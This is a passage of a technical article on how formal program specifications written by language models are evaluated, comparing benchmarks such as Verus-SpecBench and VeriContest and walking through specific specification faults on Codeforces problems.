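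This kind of evidence is close to what users care about but hard to turn into a score for the specification. A postcondition may miss a bug because it is too weak, or because the description it came from left out the behaviour that went wrong. The evaluator must also check that the postcondition accepts correct behaviour.

Lahiri's 2024 study removed the need for faulty programs. It altered the correct outputs in a set of tests and measured the share of altered outputs that the specification rejected. An evaluator could therefore score a specification before anyone had written the program. Many of the specifications were in Dafny and contained quantifiers, so the study used a solver to decide whether a specification accepted an output.

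The search problem shows how the score works. For the array 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 and k = 20, the correct output is 1. Suppose the altered outputs are −1, 0, 2, 3 and 4. A postcondition without the "leftmost" condition rejects −1, 0 and 4 but accepts 2 and 3, so it scores 60%. The faithful postcondition rejects all five and scores 100%.

If the problem asked for any position of k, the postcondition without "leftmost" would be faithful but would still score 60%. Lahiri measured the share of altered outputs that a specification rejects, rather than requiring it to reject all of them, because some problems have several correct answers. A score below 100% can therefore mean either that the specification is too weak or that some of the altered outputs are correct.

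The method nevertheless exposed the experts' mistakes mentioned earlier, three wrong labels and two copying errors in all. Lahiri acknowledges that the altered outputs should resemble the mistakes people and AI systems really make. Verus-SpecBench later addressed this by using wrong outputs from contestants' programs.

A specification can also reject most bugs and still be wrong. Dai and colleagues tested specifications that GPT-5.4 mini wrote for HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests. The specifications that accepted every correct output rejected 78% of the mutants, but only 18% of all specifications both accepted every correct output and rejected every mutant. The average problem had about five mutants, so a specification could miss one and still reject most of them.

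### Refuting a specification with one example

*Neuro-Symbolic Generation and Validation of Memory-Aware Formal Function Specifications* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that one counterexample is enough to show that a specification is wrong. Its benchmark, LeetCode-C-Spec, contains 200 C problems, of which 41 involve binary trees and 14 involve linked lists.

These specifications must describe the computer's memory as well as the values in it. For a function that reverses a linked list, the precondition requires that a pointer p leads to a well-formed list with contents l. The postcondition requires that the returned pointer leads to a well-formed list with the same contents in reverse order. The logic also requires that the elements of a list occupy separate parts of memory. Zhang and colleagues argue that language models judge such details poorly.

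LeetCode usually provides two or three examples with each problem. Zhang and colleagues turn an example into a refutation in three steps:

1. A model and a set of fixed conversion programs translate the example into the proof language Coq.
2. A model writes a Coq statement saying that the result required by the specification differs from the expected output.
3. A tool called Hammer tries to prove the statement with several automatic provers. If it succeeds, the specification is wrong.

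In one example, the task is to insert 4 into an empty search tree, but the specification inserts the value plus one. Refuting the specification means proving that a tree containing 5 differs from a tree containing 4. To guard against fake refutations, a program rejects any file that adds its own axioms or skips part of a proof.

If Hammer fails, the specification may be right, or the proof may be too hard for the tool. A larger limitation is that LeetCode's examples contain only correct outputs, so a refutation can show that a postcondition rejects a correct output, but not that it accepts a wrong one. A postcondition that is always true would pass every example.

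The refutation negates only the postcondition, so it does little to check preconditions. Zhang and colleagues also removed limits such as 0 ≤ m, n ≤ 200 from the problem statements, which they considered irrelevant to the relation between input and output. They report that refutation filtered out wrong specifications that model judges had accepted. Verus-SpecBench also looks for proofs about individual cases, but its cases include invalid inputs and wrong outputs, so it can catch specifications that accept them.

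### Comparing answers in two languages

Without a reference, program or test to check against, an evaluator can compare a model's answers with one another. In plurality voting, a model writes many specifications for the same problem, a solver groups the equivalent ones, and the evaluator accepts the largest group. This works only if correct answers are more common than any single mistake.

Dai and colleagues found a task on which voting chose a wrong specification. The program must return the largest index whose element is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. Of 30 specifications by Qwen3.6-Flash, 8 shared a mistake that made −1 always acceptable, and only 5 were correct. For the array 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, the right output is 1, but the winning specification also accepts −1, so a faulty program that never checks index 1 would pass.

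Their solution is to have the model write the specification in two specially constructed languages. An algorithm cuts ten of the model's ordinary specifications into fragments, which become the building blocks of the new languages. It chooses the cuts so that each of the ten can be written in both languages but has a different structure in each. The model then writes ten specifications in each language, and the method accepts a specification only if a solver proves it equivalent to one in the other language. They hope the model is less likely to repeat a mistake when it has to build the formula in a different way.

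Dai and colleagues compared this method with voting and with a round-trip check, in which a model translates a specification into English and then back into logic. The check accepts the specification if the result is equivalent to the original. But a wrong specification can easily pass, because a clear English description of it can lead back to the same specification.

In the table, a specification counts as correct if it passes at least 80% of the tests with correct outputs, fails none of them and rejects every mutant. The solver can leave the remaining tests undecided. The shares of correct specifications are averages over three model settings. LiveCodeBench is a collection of harder contest problems.

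| Method | Correct among accepted, HumanEval+ | Correct among accepted, LiveCodeBench | Tasks with an accepted specification, HumanEval+ | Tasks with an accepted specification, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two languages | 67% | 58% | 30% | 9% |
| Plurality voting | 58% | 44% | 73% | 49% |
| Round trip | 55% | 29% | 65% | 52% |

The new method is more reliable, but it leaves most tasks without an answer. This is often justified, because the model's initial attempts included a correct specification for only 39% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 13% of the LiveCodeBench tasks. Voting accepted a specification for far more tasks than that, so many of those it accepted must have been wrong.

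A third or more of the specifications that the new method accepts are still wrong. Changing the language reduces shared mistakes only modestly. On HumanEval+, two wrong specifications were equivalent 25.2% of the time when both were in ordinary logic, and 21.9% of the time when they were in different constructed languages. On LiveCodeBench, the rate fell from 10.1% to 5.7%. Both constructed languages come from the same initial attempts, so if the model misunderstood the problem in all of those attempts, using either language is unlikely to correct the mistake.

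### What each method needs and misses

| Method | What it needs | Faults it can miss | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence proof | A reference specification, and tests or experts for when the proof fails | Errors that the reference shares | Ye and colleagues; Xie and colleagues (preconditions only) |
| Verifying correct code | A correct program and a proof | Postconditions that accept too much and preconditions that accept too little | 35.6% of verified specifications scored at least 0.75 on both postcondition measures in *Spec-Harness* |
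| Model as judge | The problem statement | Subtle faults, and misreadings that the judge shares | The judge accepted 49 of 191 faulty specifications (Agarwal and colleagues) |
| Catching bugs | Faulty programs or altered outputs | Faults that none of the bugs reveal, and excessive strictness unless correct outputs are also tested | Postconditions caught one in eight real bugs (Endres and colleagues) |
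| Refutation by example | Correct examples and an automatic prover | Postconditions that accept too much, and most faults in preconditions | Refutation caught errors that model judges had accepted (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Two languages | Repeated answers from a model and a solver | Misreadings that recur in both languages | 67% and 58% of accepted specifications were correct (Dai and colleagues) |

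## How agents' specifications go wrong

Agarwal and colleagues examine faulty specifications for four Codeforces problems and the hacks that exposed them. They chose the cases as illustrations, so the cases show what kinds of fault occur but not how often. Three of the problems accept any of several correct answers, and the fourth has only one correct answer per input.

The agents could test their drafts only on cases that a specification should accept, so they had no warning of the omissions in the first three problems.

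### Pairs without a common factor

Problem 1051B gives two integers, l and r. The program must split all the integers from l to r into pairs so that the greatest common divisor (gcd) of each pair is 1. There are at most 300,000 integers, but they can be as large as 10¹⁸. Any valid pairing is acceptable.

The postcondition by gpt5.3-codex correctly requires the right number of pairs, with every number between l and r and no number used twice. But its only condition on common factors is this:

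```rust
p.a % 2 != 0 || p.b % 2 != 0
```

At least one number in each pair must be odd. This condition is necessary because two even numbers share the factor 2, but it isn't sufficient because numbers can share other factors. In two of the hacks, l is 3 and r is 6, so the numbers can be paired in three ways.

| Pairing | gcd of each pair | Correct | Postcondition by gpt5.3-codex |
|---|---|---|---|
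| (3, 4), (5, 6) | 1, 1 | Yes | Accepts |
| (3, 5), (4, 6) | 1, 2 | No | Rejects |
| (3, 6), (4, 5) | 3, 1 | No | Accepts |

Both hacks contain the last pairing. Among pairs of large numbers chosen at random, the condition is wrong about nearly one in five of those it accepts, because about 75% of all pairs are not both even but only about 61% have a gcd of 1.

A simple wrong program meets the whole postcondition. It pairs the smallest number with the largest, the second smallest with the second largest, and so on. Each pair adds up to l + r, which is odd because the problem guarantees that r − l is odd. Every pair therefore has one odd and one even number, so a programmer could prove the program correct against this postcondition. In one of the hacks, the attacked program printed 3 6 and then 4 5, as this method would.

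The condition should have been `gcd(p.a, p.b) == 1`. The `exec_spec` translator allows recursive functions, so the agent could have defined the gcd by Euclid's method, shown here in simplified form:

```rust
spec fn gcd(a: i64, b: i64) -> i64 {
    if b == 0 { a } else { gcd(b, a % b) }
}
```

For 3 and 6, Euclid's algorithm goes from gcd(3, 6) to gcd(6, 3) to gcd(3, 0), which is 3, so the corrected postcondition rejects the pair. The algorithm takes fewer than 90 steps even for numbers near 10¹⁸.

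A correct program, just as simple as the wrong one, pairs each number with its neighbour. This works because any common factor of two consecutive integers must divide their difference, which is 1. A valid pairing therefore always exists, so gpt5.3-codex was right to accept only outputs that begin with YES, although the problem statement also mentions the answer NO.

### A comparison that the postcondition never uses

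In problem 1027C, the program must choose four sticks that form a rectangle with the smallest possible P²/S, where P is the perimeter and S is the area. For a rectangle with sides a and b, this ratio is 4(a + b)²/(ab).

gpt5.3-codex evidently noticed that the problem asks for the best rectangle, because it wrote a function called `score_leq` to compare two of them. The function returns true if a rectangle with sides a and b is at least as good as one with sides c and d:

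```rust
(a + b) * (a + b) * c * d <= (c + d) * (c + d) * a * b
```

This compares the two ratios, multiplied out to avoid fractions. It is correct, but the postcondition never calls it. The postcondition checks only that the list contains the sticks needed for the rectangle, so it accepts every rectangle the program could have chosen.

The list in the hack has 17 sticks: eleven of length 1 and two each of lengths 3, 9 and 15. The attacked program's rectangle of 9, 9, 15 and 15 has a ratio of 48²/135, or about 17.07, while a square of four sticks of length 1 has a ratio of 4²/1 = 16. No rectangle can do better than a square, because

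4(a + b)²/(ab) − 16 = 4(a − b)²/(ab) ≥ 0.

The unused function would have caught the error. With a = 9, b = 15 and c = d = 1, the left side is 576 and the right side is 540, so the function returns false. The postcondition needed one more condition, in which x and y are the sides of the output and `feasible_pair` is the agent's own test of whether the list has the necessary sticks:

```rust
forall |i: usize, j: usize| 0 <= i < n && 0 <= j < n ==>
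    (feasible_pair(st, st[i], st[j]) ==> score_leq(x, y, st[i], st[j]))
```

kimi-k2.6 left out much more. Its postcondition requires only that the four output numbers form two equal pairs. In one hack, the sticks have lengths 1, 1, 10,000 and 10,000, so the program has to use all four. The postcondition accepts 12, 12, 1 and 1, although the list has no stick of length 12. Other hacks showed that it also accepts four zeros and four copies of −1. A program could therefore meet the postcondition by printing four zeros for every list without looking at the sticks.

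The precondition by kimi-k2.6 also omits the promise that every list allows a rectangle. The hack that exposes this has 100 sticks with different lengths, from 1000 to 1099, so no two sticks can form opposite sides. The precondition should have required two separate pairs of equal sticks in every list.

### A promise that makes an answer possible

Problem 1028C gives n rectangles with sides parallel to the axes. The statement guarantees that some n − 1 of them share a point, and the program must find a point with integer coordinates that lies in at least n − 1 rectangles. n is at most 132,674, and the rectangles' coordinates range from −10⁹ to 10⁹.

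The preconditions by gpt5.3-codex and gemini-3.1pro check the number of rectangles and the limits on their coordinates, but both omit the problem's promise that some point lies in at least n − 1 of the n rectangles. The hack that exposes this has three rectangles, so some point should lie in at least two of them. All three run from x = 0 to x = 2, and their vertical ranges are 0 to 2, 4 to 6 and 8 to 10, so no two overlap. The Codeforces validator rejects this input, but both preconditions accept it.

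If the postcondition is correct, such a precondition makes verification impossible, even for a program that solves every official test. The program must return a correct point for every input that the precondition accepts, and no correct point exists for these three rectangles. By contrast, when the search problem's precondition omitted sortedness, a slower program could still meet the specification.

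The missing promise would show up in the proof that the program always returns a point. A natural solution leaves out each rectangle in turn, finds where the others overlap, and returns a corner of the first nonempty overlap. The programmer has to prove that at least one of the overlaps isn't empty, which follows only from the promise.

Checking a limit on a coordinate takes one comparison, but checking the promise that a suitable point exists can require a search. If an agent writes the promise directly and Verus can't prove the result for a test case, the evaluator has to look for the point among about 4 × 10¹⁸ candidates with integer coordinates in the allowed range. At a billion candidates per second, ruling them all out would take more than 120 years.

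An agent can shorten the search with some geometry. Suppose that several rectangles share a point. Move that point left until it meets the left edge of one of them, then down until it meets a bottom edge. It is still inside all of them. The precondition therefore only has to consider points that combine the left edge of one rectangle with the bottom edge of another:

```rust
exists |k: usize, a: usize, b: usize|
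    0 <= k < n && 0 <= a < n && 0 <= b < n
    && (forall |i: usize| 0 <= i < n ==>
        (i == k || contains(rects[i], rects[a].x1, rects[b].y1)))
```

Here k is the rectangle that may be left out. For the three rectangles in the hack, the only candidates are (0, 0), (0, 4) and (0, 8). Each lies in just one rectangle, so the condition is false.

This version is practical for short inputs, but its four nested loops are too slow for 132,674 rectangles. A version fast enough for that many would have to calculate the overlaps efficiently, so its precondition would contain most of a solution to the problem.

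Some promises about the input are much easier to write as preconditions. Chen and colleagues show a specification for a LeetCode problem that asks for two numbers in a list that add up to a target. The problem statement says that exactly one solution exists, so the precondition checks every pair of positions and requires exactly one to have the right sum. The statement already limits the search to positions in the list, so the specification's writer doesn't have to work out a range to search.

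The wording of the task may have contributed to the omission in 1028C. The problem's introduction states the promise as a plain fact, and the input format section contains only numerical limits. The agents' instructions asked for all constraints on the input, but their examples were limits on n, array lengths and ranges of values.

A precondition may be hard to write even if it is easy to review, especially if it also has to run. Xie and colleagues describe preconditions as "simple input constraints" that people can easily check by reading. This is probably true even of 1028C, since a careful reader could notice that the promise is missing.

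*Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi, 2026) also found that models generally do better on preconditions. It tested 24 models on 40 tasks adapted from HumanEval, with specifications written as Python functions. Only 19 of the tasks had a precondition, and ten of those needed no quantifier, so the result is weak evidence about promises like the one in 1028C.

### A postcondition with a bug in its algorithm

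In problem 2074D, the input is a set of circles whose centres lie on the x-axis. The program must count the points with integer coordinates that lie inside or on at least one circle. A point in several circles counts once.

The most direct postcondition is that the output equals the number of points that meet the problem's condition. But `exec_spec` has no operation for this kind of count, so an agent has to write the counting procedure itself. gemini-3.1pro and opus4.6 both did this, in different ways.

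gemini-3.1pro counted row by row. For each circle and each integer y, its specification finds the interval of x values inside the circle. It then sorts the intervals with its own merge sort, joins those that overlap, and adds up the lengths. One of the hacks that exposed a fault has only two circles, one of radius 2 centred at x = 0 and one of radius 1 centred at x = 1. The correct answer is 13, but the postcondition rejects it.

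opus4.6 counted column by column. If a circle has radius r and centre c, the highest integer point in column x has height

⌊√(r² − (x − c)²)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. Let h(x) be the greatest such height among the circles that reach column x. Because all the centres lie on the x-axis, the covered points in that column run from −h(x) to h(x) without a gap, and there are 2h(x) + 1 of them. The postcondition requires the output to equal the sum of these numbers, with each column counted once.

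| | x = −2 | x = −1 | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height in the large circle | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Height in the small circle | – | – | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Greatest height, h(x) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Points in the column | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The total is 13, and opus4.6's specification passed every test for the problem.

Counting by rows also gives 13 points, with 5 in the row y = 0, 3 each in the rows y = 1 and y = −1, and 1 each in the rows y = 2 and y = −2. gemini-3.1pro's plan was therefore sound, and the mistake must be in how the specification implements it. The postcondition also rejects the correct answers to the sample input in the problem statement, so the agent could have found the fault by trying that sample.

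Unlike the other faults, this one is a programming bug rather than a missing requirement or a misinterpretation of the problem. gemini-3.1pro wrote the faulty program in a language with few debugging tools, and that program became the definition of a correct answer. As a result, a correct solution can't be verified against it, and only a program with the same mistakes could meet it.

### When a specification solves the problem again

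A postcondition that recalculates the answer and requires an exact match can be faithful if the algorithm is right and each input has only one correct output. If a problem accepts several answers, as the other three do, the postcondition will reject all but the one it calculates. Recalculating the answer is tempting because it replaces describing the output with a familiar programming task.

Postconditions that calculate their own expected answer seem to be common in CodeSpecBench too. More than a fifth of the failures that Chen and colleagues categorise are mismatches such as "expected 6520, got 0", which a postcondition can produce only if it has calculated an answer to compare against.

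Prasetya and colleagues provide some evidence that specifications of this kind are harder to get right. They sorted their 40 postconditions by the constructs that the reference version needs:

| Reference postcondition | Tasks |
|---|---|
| No quantifiers | 5 |
| Quantifiers, but none nested | 7 |
| Nested quantifiers | 11 |
| Explicit loops or recursion | 17 |

More than half of the models solved most of the tasks in the first three groups, but most models failed on the tasks in the last group, which needed loops or recursion. That group included all ten of the hardest tasks. The models tested were older ones, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so newer ones may do better. The tasks in the last group may also describe more complicated behaviour, which would make them harder in any form.

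All 24 models failed on one problem. Given a list of strings, the program must return the string with the longest "stutter", which is a run of at least two copies of the same letter. The best attempts, by Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.0, had nearly correct logic and passed 93% of the tests, but they read "letter" as "character" and so counted repeated digits such as "11" as stutters.

Another task is to replace each run of spaces with a single dash and leave other characters that are neither letters nor digits unchanged. Some of Claude 3.7's postconditions failed only on a test with a vertical tab, a rarely used control character, because they treated it as a space. Prasetya and colleagues accept that the description is arguably ambiguous here, so this failure, unlike the omissions in the Codeforces problems, may be due as much to the task as to the model.

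### How common the different faults are

Chen and colleagues classified the errors in two models' specifications for LeetCode problems.

| Category | Example | GPT-5-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong data type | Requires a whole number where text is valid | 24.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong range | Rejects 134,217,727 as above a limit of 10⁸ | 23.3% | 22.5% |
| Wrong output | Expects 6520 when the output is 0 | 21.5% | 23.7% |
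| Wrong function interface | Takes two arguments instead of four | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| Wrong structure | Requires a row of the wrong length | 8.3% | 10.3% |
| Wrong relation between values | Requires a strictly increasing list | 5.6% | 6.2% |
| Does not run | Contains invalid syntax | 0.2% | 0.6% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that badly specified input constraints cause about half of the failures, since wrong types and ranges account for 48% of failures for one model and 54% for the other. But they based their categories on the error messages that specifications produced when they ran. A specification that wrongly accepts a case produces no error message, so their categories appear to exclude failures caused by missing conditions.

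That gap is serious because missing conditions were the more common problem. GPT-5-mini's specifications accepted every valid case for 82.0% of the problems but rejected every invalid case for only 59.7%. The table is better read as a breakdown of what makes a specification too strict or unusable. Its percentages are shares of failed test cases, so one specification with a wrong type can contribute many failures.

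*POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) examined 50 incorrect sets of postconditions written by GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. It attributed 54% to misuse of the specification language or its functions and 34% to "semantic overreach", in which the postcondition requires behaviour that neither the code nor the documentation supports. Mismatched brackets and missing checks for null values made up the remaining 12%. None of these categories covers a postcondition that is simply too weak.

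Whether models' specifications tend to be too strict or too loose also depends on the task. In the part of CodeSpecBench based on whole software projects, the specifications more often rejected valid behaviour. Some depended on internal details of the code. One used Python's `len` function to check that two inputs had the same length, so it failed on valid data in a format that doesn't support `len`. Contest problems have no internal state to get wrong in this way, so the Codeforces case studies can't show how often this happens.

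A single specification can be too strict in one place and too loose in another. *Spec-Harness* gives the example of a Java method that switches the case of a letter and leaves other characters unchanged. The method verifies against the model's specification, even though the specification has both faults. The postcondition requires only that a lowercase letter become some uppercase letter, so it would allow the method to turn "c" into "Q". It allows any result for any input other than a lowercase letter. The precondition is too strict because it rules out valid inputs such as "+".

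Models that see the code can also copy a bug from the program into the specification. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, this copying accounted for 82% of the wrong programs that verified against GPT-5.5's specifications. The agents in Verus-SpecBench see only the problem statement, so they can't copy bugs this way.

Agents may be able to repair some of these faults if they see cases that a specification should reject. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) compared specifications for 110 Dafny programs with expert solutions. Four of the specifications had a precondition that was too loose or a postcondition that was too strict. The researchers added tests that should fail verification and told Claude Opus 4.5 whenever one passed. The model then produced correct solutions for all four programs. That is too few to establish a success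 rate, but the Verus-SpecBench agents never received this kind of feedback.

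## What agents score, and under which conditions

Google's gemini-3.1pro has the highest published score for writing specifications on these benchmarks, 77.8% on Verus-SpecBench. The same model scores 22.56% on VeriContest, so a score means little unless the reader knows the conditions of the test.

| Benchmark | Language | Best model | Specifications that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verus-SpecBench | Verus | gemini-3.1pro | 77.8% |
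| VeriContest | Verus | GPT-5.5 | 57.16% |
| VERINA | Lean | o3 | 52.3% |
| CodeSpecBench, single functions | Python | GPT-5-mini | 47.0% |
| CodeSpecBench, software projects | Python | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 20.2% |

### Six agents on Verus-SpecBench

Agarwal and colleagues tested three closed models and three open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each agent had $2.50 and 75 minutes per task. The last column below is calculated from the averages they published for the four test sets. A solved task counts as 100% of its tests passed, so the average over failed tasks can be worked out from the average over all tasks.

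| Model | Tasks solved | Tests passed on failed tasks (range over the four sets) |
|---|---|---|
| gemini-3.1pro | 77.8% | 51–67% |
| gpt5.3-codex | 57.8% | 45–79% |
| opus4.6 | 51.1% | 29–40% |
| kimi-k2.6 (open) | 25.5% | 6–13% |
| deepseek-v4pro (open) | 24.3% | 14–24% |
| glm-5.1 (open) | 21.5% | 9–20% |

For example, kimi-k2.6 passed an average of 35.0% of the tests with valid inputs. The 25.5% of tasks it solved account for 25.5 points of that average. The remaining 9.5 points come from the tasks it didn't solve, where it passed about 13% of these tests on average.

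When gpt5.3-codex failed a task, its specification usually still passed many of the tests. The open models' failed attempts passed less than a quarter. Even a specification that accepts everything would pass all the tests it should accept, so most of these attempts must have produced nothing the evaluator could use. This fits the compile and syntax errors that dominate the open models' results in several test sets. Agarwal and colleagues chart those errors without percentages, but the averages imply that at most 65% of kimi-k2.6's tasks ended with a specification that did not compile.

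The budget may have limited some models more than others. Agarwal and colleagues point out that providers price repeated text differently and that a slow connection leaves time for fewer rounds of work. Token prices also differ, at $12 per million output tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro and $25 for Claude Opus 4.7, according to Xie and colleagues. If opus4.6 cost as much as its successor, $2.50 paid for less than half as much output from it as from gemini-3.1pro.

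Scores fall as the problems get harder. gemini-3.1pro solved 90% of the problems rated 600 to 900, 62% of those rated 1800 to 2100 and 50% of those rated 2400 to 2700. gpt5.3-codex fell from 73% to 27% between the easiest and hardest groups, and the open models scored close to zero above 2100. The hardest groups contain few problems, so those figures are rough. Failures on the easiest problems are more surprising than failures on the hard ones, and even the best agent got 10% of the easiest wrong.

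At least one of the three closed models solved 486 of the 581 tasks, or 84%. gemini-3.1pro solved 452 of these, including 84 that neither of the others solved. The other two models added only 34.

### Three attempts at the same tasks

Agarwal and colleagues ran gpt5.3-codex three times on the whole benchmark, and it solved 57.8%, 55.9% and 56.6% of the tasks. Its overall score was similar each time, but which tasks it solved varied much more. It solved 75.6% of the tasks at least once but only 34.8% in all three runs.

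To see what these figures mean, suppose that every task had the same chance of success, p, in every run. The three runs produced 990 successes in 1,743 attempts, so p is about 0.568. The expected shares would then be

- solved at least once: 1 − (1 − p)³ ≈ 92%;
- solved every time: p³ ≈ 18%.

The published rates are precise enough to work out how many tasks the agent solved once and how many it solved twice.

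| Runs in which the agent solved the task | Tasks | Expected with equal chances |
|---|---|---|
| None | 142 | 47 |
| One | 90 | 185 |
| Two | 147 | 243 |
| Three | 202 | 106 |

Far more tasks are at the two extremes than if every task were equally likely to be solved, so some tasks are consistently easy for this agent and others consistently hard. The task alone doesn't determine the result, though. The two middle rows, where runs on the same task had different results, contain 237 tasks, or 41% of the benchmark. A run solved a task 76% of the time when another run had solved it, and 31% of the time when another run had failed.

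To benefit from the 75.6%, a user would have to recognise which of the three specifications is correct. Neither the visible tests, which include no cases that a specification should reject, nor the agent's own judgement can reliably identify it.

### Ten models with a single reply

In VeriContest, a model answers once, without tools or error messages. These are the scores in the November version:

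| Model | Specification | Code | Proof | All three from the description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.16% | 97.51% | 13.82% | 6.76% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27.24% | 95.43% | 12.52% | 3.58% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22.66% | 53.08% | 6.16% | 1.29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.56% | 94.14% | 12.92% | 3.68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.30% | 93.84% | 13.52% | 3.48% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12.13% | 92.05% | 5.47% | 1.29% |
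| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.74% | 82.21% | 6.36% | 1.19% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 7.85% | 83.90% | 6.36% | 1.49% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 3.68% | 43.34% | 5.27% | 0.70% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0.40% | 82.50% | 4.57% | 0.20% |

GPT-5.5's specification score, measured on about a thousand problems, has an uncertainty of 3 points either way. Its lead over Claude Opus 4.7 on this score is far too large to be due to chance. For the proof column, the model receives the reference specification and a correct program. Xie and colleagues found no detectable difference between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on this task.

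Many specifications failed because Verus could not read them. Syntax errors account for 72.3% of GPT-5.5's failures, 48.5% of Claude Opus 4.7's and 99.8% of Qwen 3.6's. Leaving out the unreadable specifications changes the picture considerably:

| Model | Correct, of all specifications | Correct, of those that Verus could read |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | about 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27% | about 42% |
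| GPT-5.4 mini | 8% | about 16% |

Qwen 3.6 wrote only about six readable specifications, and four of them were correct. The unreadable specifications may belong to harder problems, so fixing their syntax wouldn't necessarily raise the scores to the levels in the last column. Still, GPT-5.5 seems to have lost more points through notation errors than through misstated requirements, while Claude Opus 4.7 often misstated the requirements too.

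Scores in the last column of the main table are low partly because a model can make one job easier at the expense of another. On LeetCode problem 34, which asks for the first and last position of a number, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a correct program and Verus accepted its proof, but the attempt counts as a failure because the postcondition required only that the result contain two numbers. GPT-5.5 wrote a much stronger specification but also failed, because its proof did not make enough use of the fact that the list is sorted.

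### Gemini's 55-point gap

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.8% on one Verus benchmark and 22.56% on the other. The conditions differ in many ways at once.

| | Verus-SpecBench | VeriContest |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Many drafts, one submission | One reply |
| Tools | Verus, files, a command line | None |
| Guidance | Almost 500 lines of instructions, documentation and a worked example | Short instructions and a worked example |
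| Spending per task | Up to $2.50 | About 5 cents |
| Problems | Codeforces | Mostly LeetCode |
| Check on preconditions | Valid and invalid inputs | Equivalence with a reference |
| Wrong outputs per problem | Median 29 | Median 2,610 |

The 5-cent figure comes from the May version of VeriContest, in which running Gemini 3.1 Pro on six kinds of task for 946 problems cost $287.

Feedback could explain a large part of the gap. An agent that leaves out a bracket gets an error message from Verus and can correct its draft, but in VeriContest the same mistake fails the task. The documentation and instructions could also prevent some of these mistakes. For a model like GPT-5.5, whose failures are mostly syntax errors, this could add more than 20 points. The gain for Gemini would depend on how many of its readable specifications were right.

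The scoring could matter too. VeriContest's reference precondition for LeetCode problem 34 limits the list to 100,000 numbers, each between −10⁹ and 10⁹. A model that leaves out one of these limits fails, because its precondition is not equivalent to the reference. In Verus-SpecBench, the same omission matters only if a test breaks the missing limit, and tests rarely break limits on length. VeriContest also has many more wrong outputs that could expose a weak postcondition. Its scoring is more lenient in one respect, because experts can approve a specification that a computer cannot run.

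Problem difficulty probably has the opposite effect, since the ratings and labels suggest that VeriContest's problems are easier overall. But the ratings measure how hard it is to write a program, not a specification, and the two sites describe their problems differently.

Researchers could separate these effects by changing one condition at a time. For example, they could test Gemini on VeriContest problems with Verus-SpecBench's tools but keep VeriContest's scoring. Until then, the two scores don't show how much of the gap comes from feedback and how much from stricter checks.

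### Two scores for GPT-5.5 on one benchmark

GPT-5.5's specification score also changed between versions of VeriContest, from 48.31% in May to 57.16% in November. One difference is that the May version scored 946 problems, while the November version has 1,006. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes 61 problems that came with the benchmark but did not count in May, because judging their outputs requires a separate program for each problem. The November version evidently includes nearly all of them.

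GPT-5.5 passed 457 problems in May and 575 in November, an increase of 118. Even if it passed all 60 of the added problems, it must also have passed at least 58 older problems that it had failed in May.

All ten models improved on both specifications and code, while no proof score moved by more than 1.5 points. Such a general rise suggests that the benchmark changed, perhaps in its references, tests or instructions. GPT-5.5's errors also suggest this. It made about 312 syntax errors in both versions, but the number of its readable specifications that failed fell from about 177 to about 119.

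Corrected references probably account for some of the 58 changed results. The November version reports 27 faults that the May version did not, and a model whose output had differed from a faulty reference could now pass. But 27 corrections are too few to account for all 58 changes. The new time limit cannot have raised the code scores, because it fell from two seconds to one.

A difference of 9 points between models can therefore be meaningless if the scores come from different versions.

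### Specifications in Python

Chen and colleagues tested 15 models from 2025 on CodeSpecBench. On single functions, GPT-5-mini scored 47.0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 46.2% and the larger GPT-5 only 40.2%. The best open model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 42.5%, much closer to the leader than the open models came on Verus-SpecBench. CodeSpecBench's use of Python may be part of the reason, because models handle the language well and very few failures came from code that would not run. The two benchmarks were run on different models, so this comparison is only suggestive.

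Some of the open models scored much higher when allowed to reason before answering. Qwen3-14B rose from 13.5% to 26.4% and Qwen3-8B from 5.8% to 16.8%. The smallest version, Qwen3-0.6B, stayed at 0.2%.

The second part of CodeSpecBench uses 500 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects. The model receives the report, the relevant code and the names of the functions that the repair changes, and writes a specification for each function. The evaluator then inserts the specifications as checks around the functions and runs the project's tests. The specifications must accept the repaired version's behaviour and reject the faulty version's behaviour in the tests that trigger the bug.

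Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored highest at 20.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 18.2%. GPT-5-mini, which led on single functions, scored 9.6%. Claude's specifications rejected the faulty behaviour for 57.2% of the tasks but accepted all the correct behaviour for only 37.4%. The 57.2% is less impressive than it looks, because a broken specification that rejects everything also rejects the faulty behaviour.

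### Proving all of VeriContest in Lean

Proofs had the lowest scores in the early results. On VERINA, Ye and colleagues reported that o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of tasks and a successful proof for 4.9%. Xie and colleagues called proof the major bottleneck in verified programming. But in October 2026, Serbanuta and colleagues published a run in which Claude Opus 5.5 proved every program in VeriContest correct.

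They work for Asymptotic, which makes Rust-Prover, so they have an interest in the result. Rust-Prover translates a Rust program and its specification into Lean, where the specification becomes one or more theorems. The 1,007 problems in the September version of the benchmark produced 1,325 theorems. Each theorem is, in effect, a claim that the program runs without an error on every allowed input and that its output meets the postcondition.

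LeetCode problem 7 gives an idea of the work. The program reverses the digits of a whole number and returns 0 if the result is too large for a 32-bit integer. For a positive input, it repeatedly moves the last digit of the remaining number to the end of the result:

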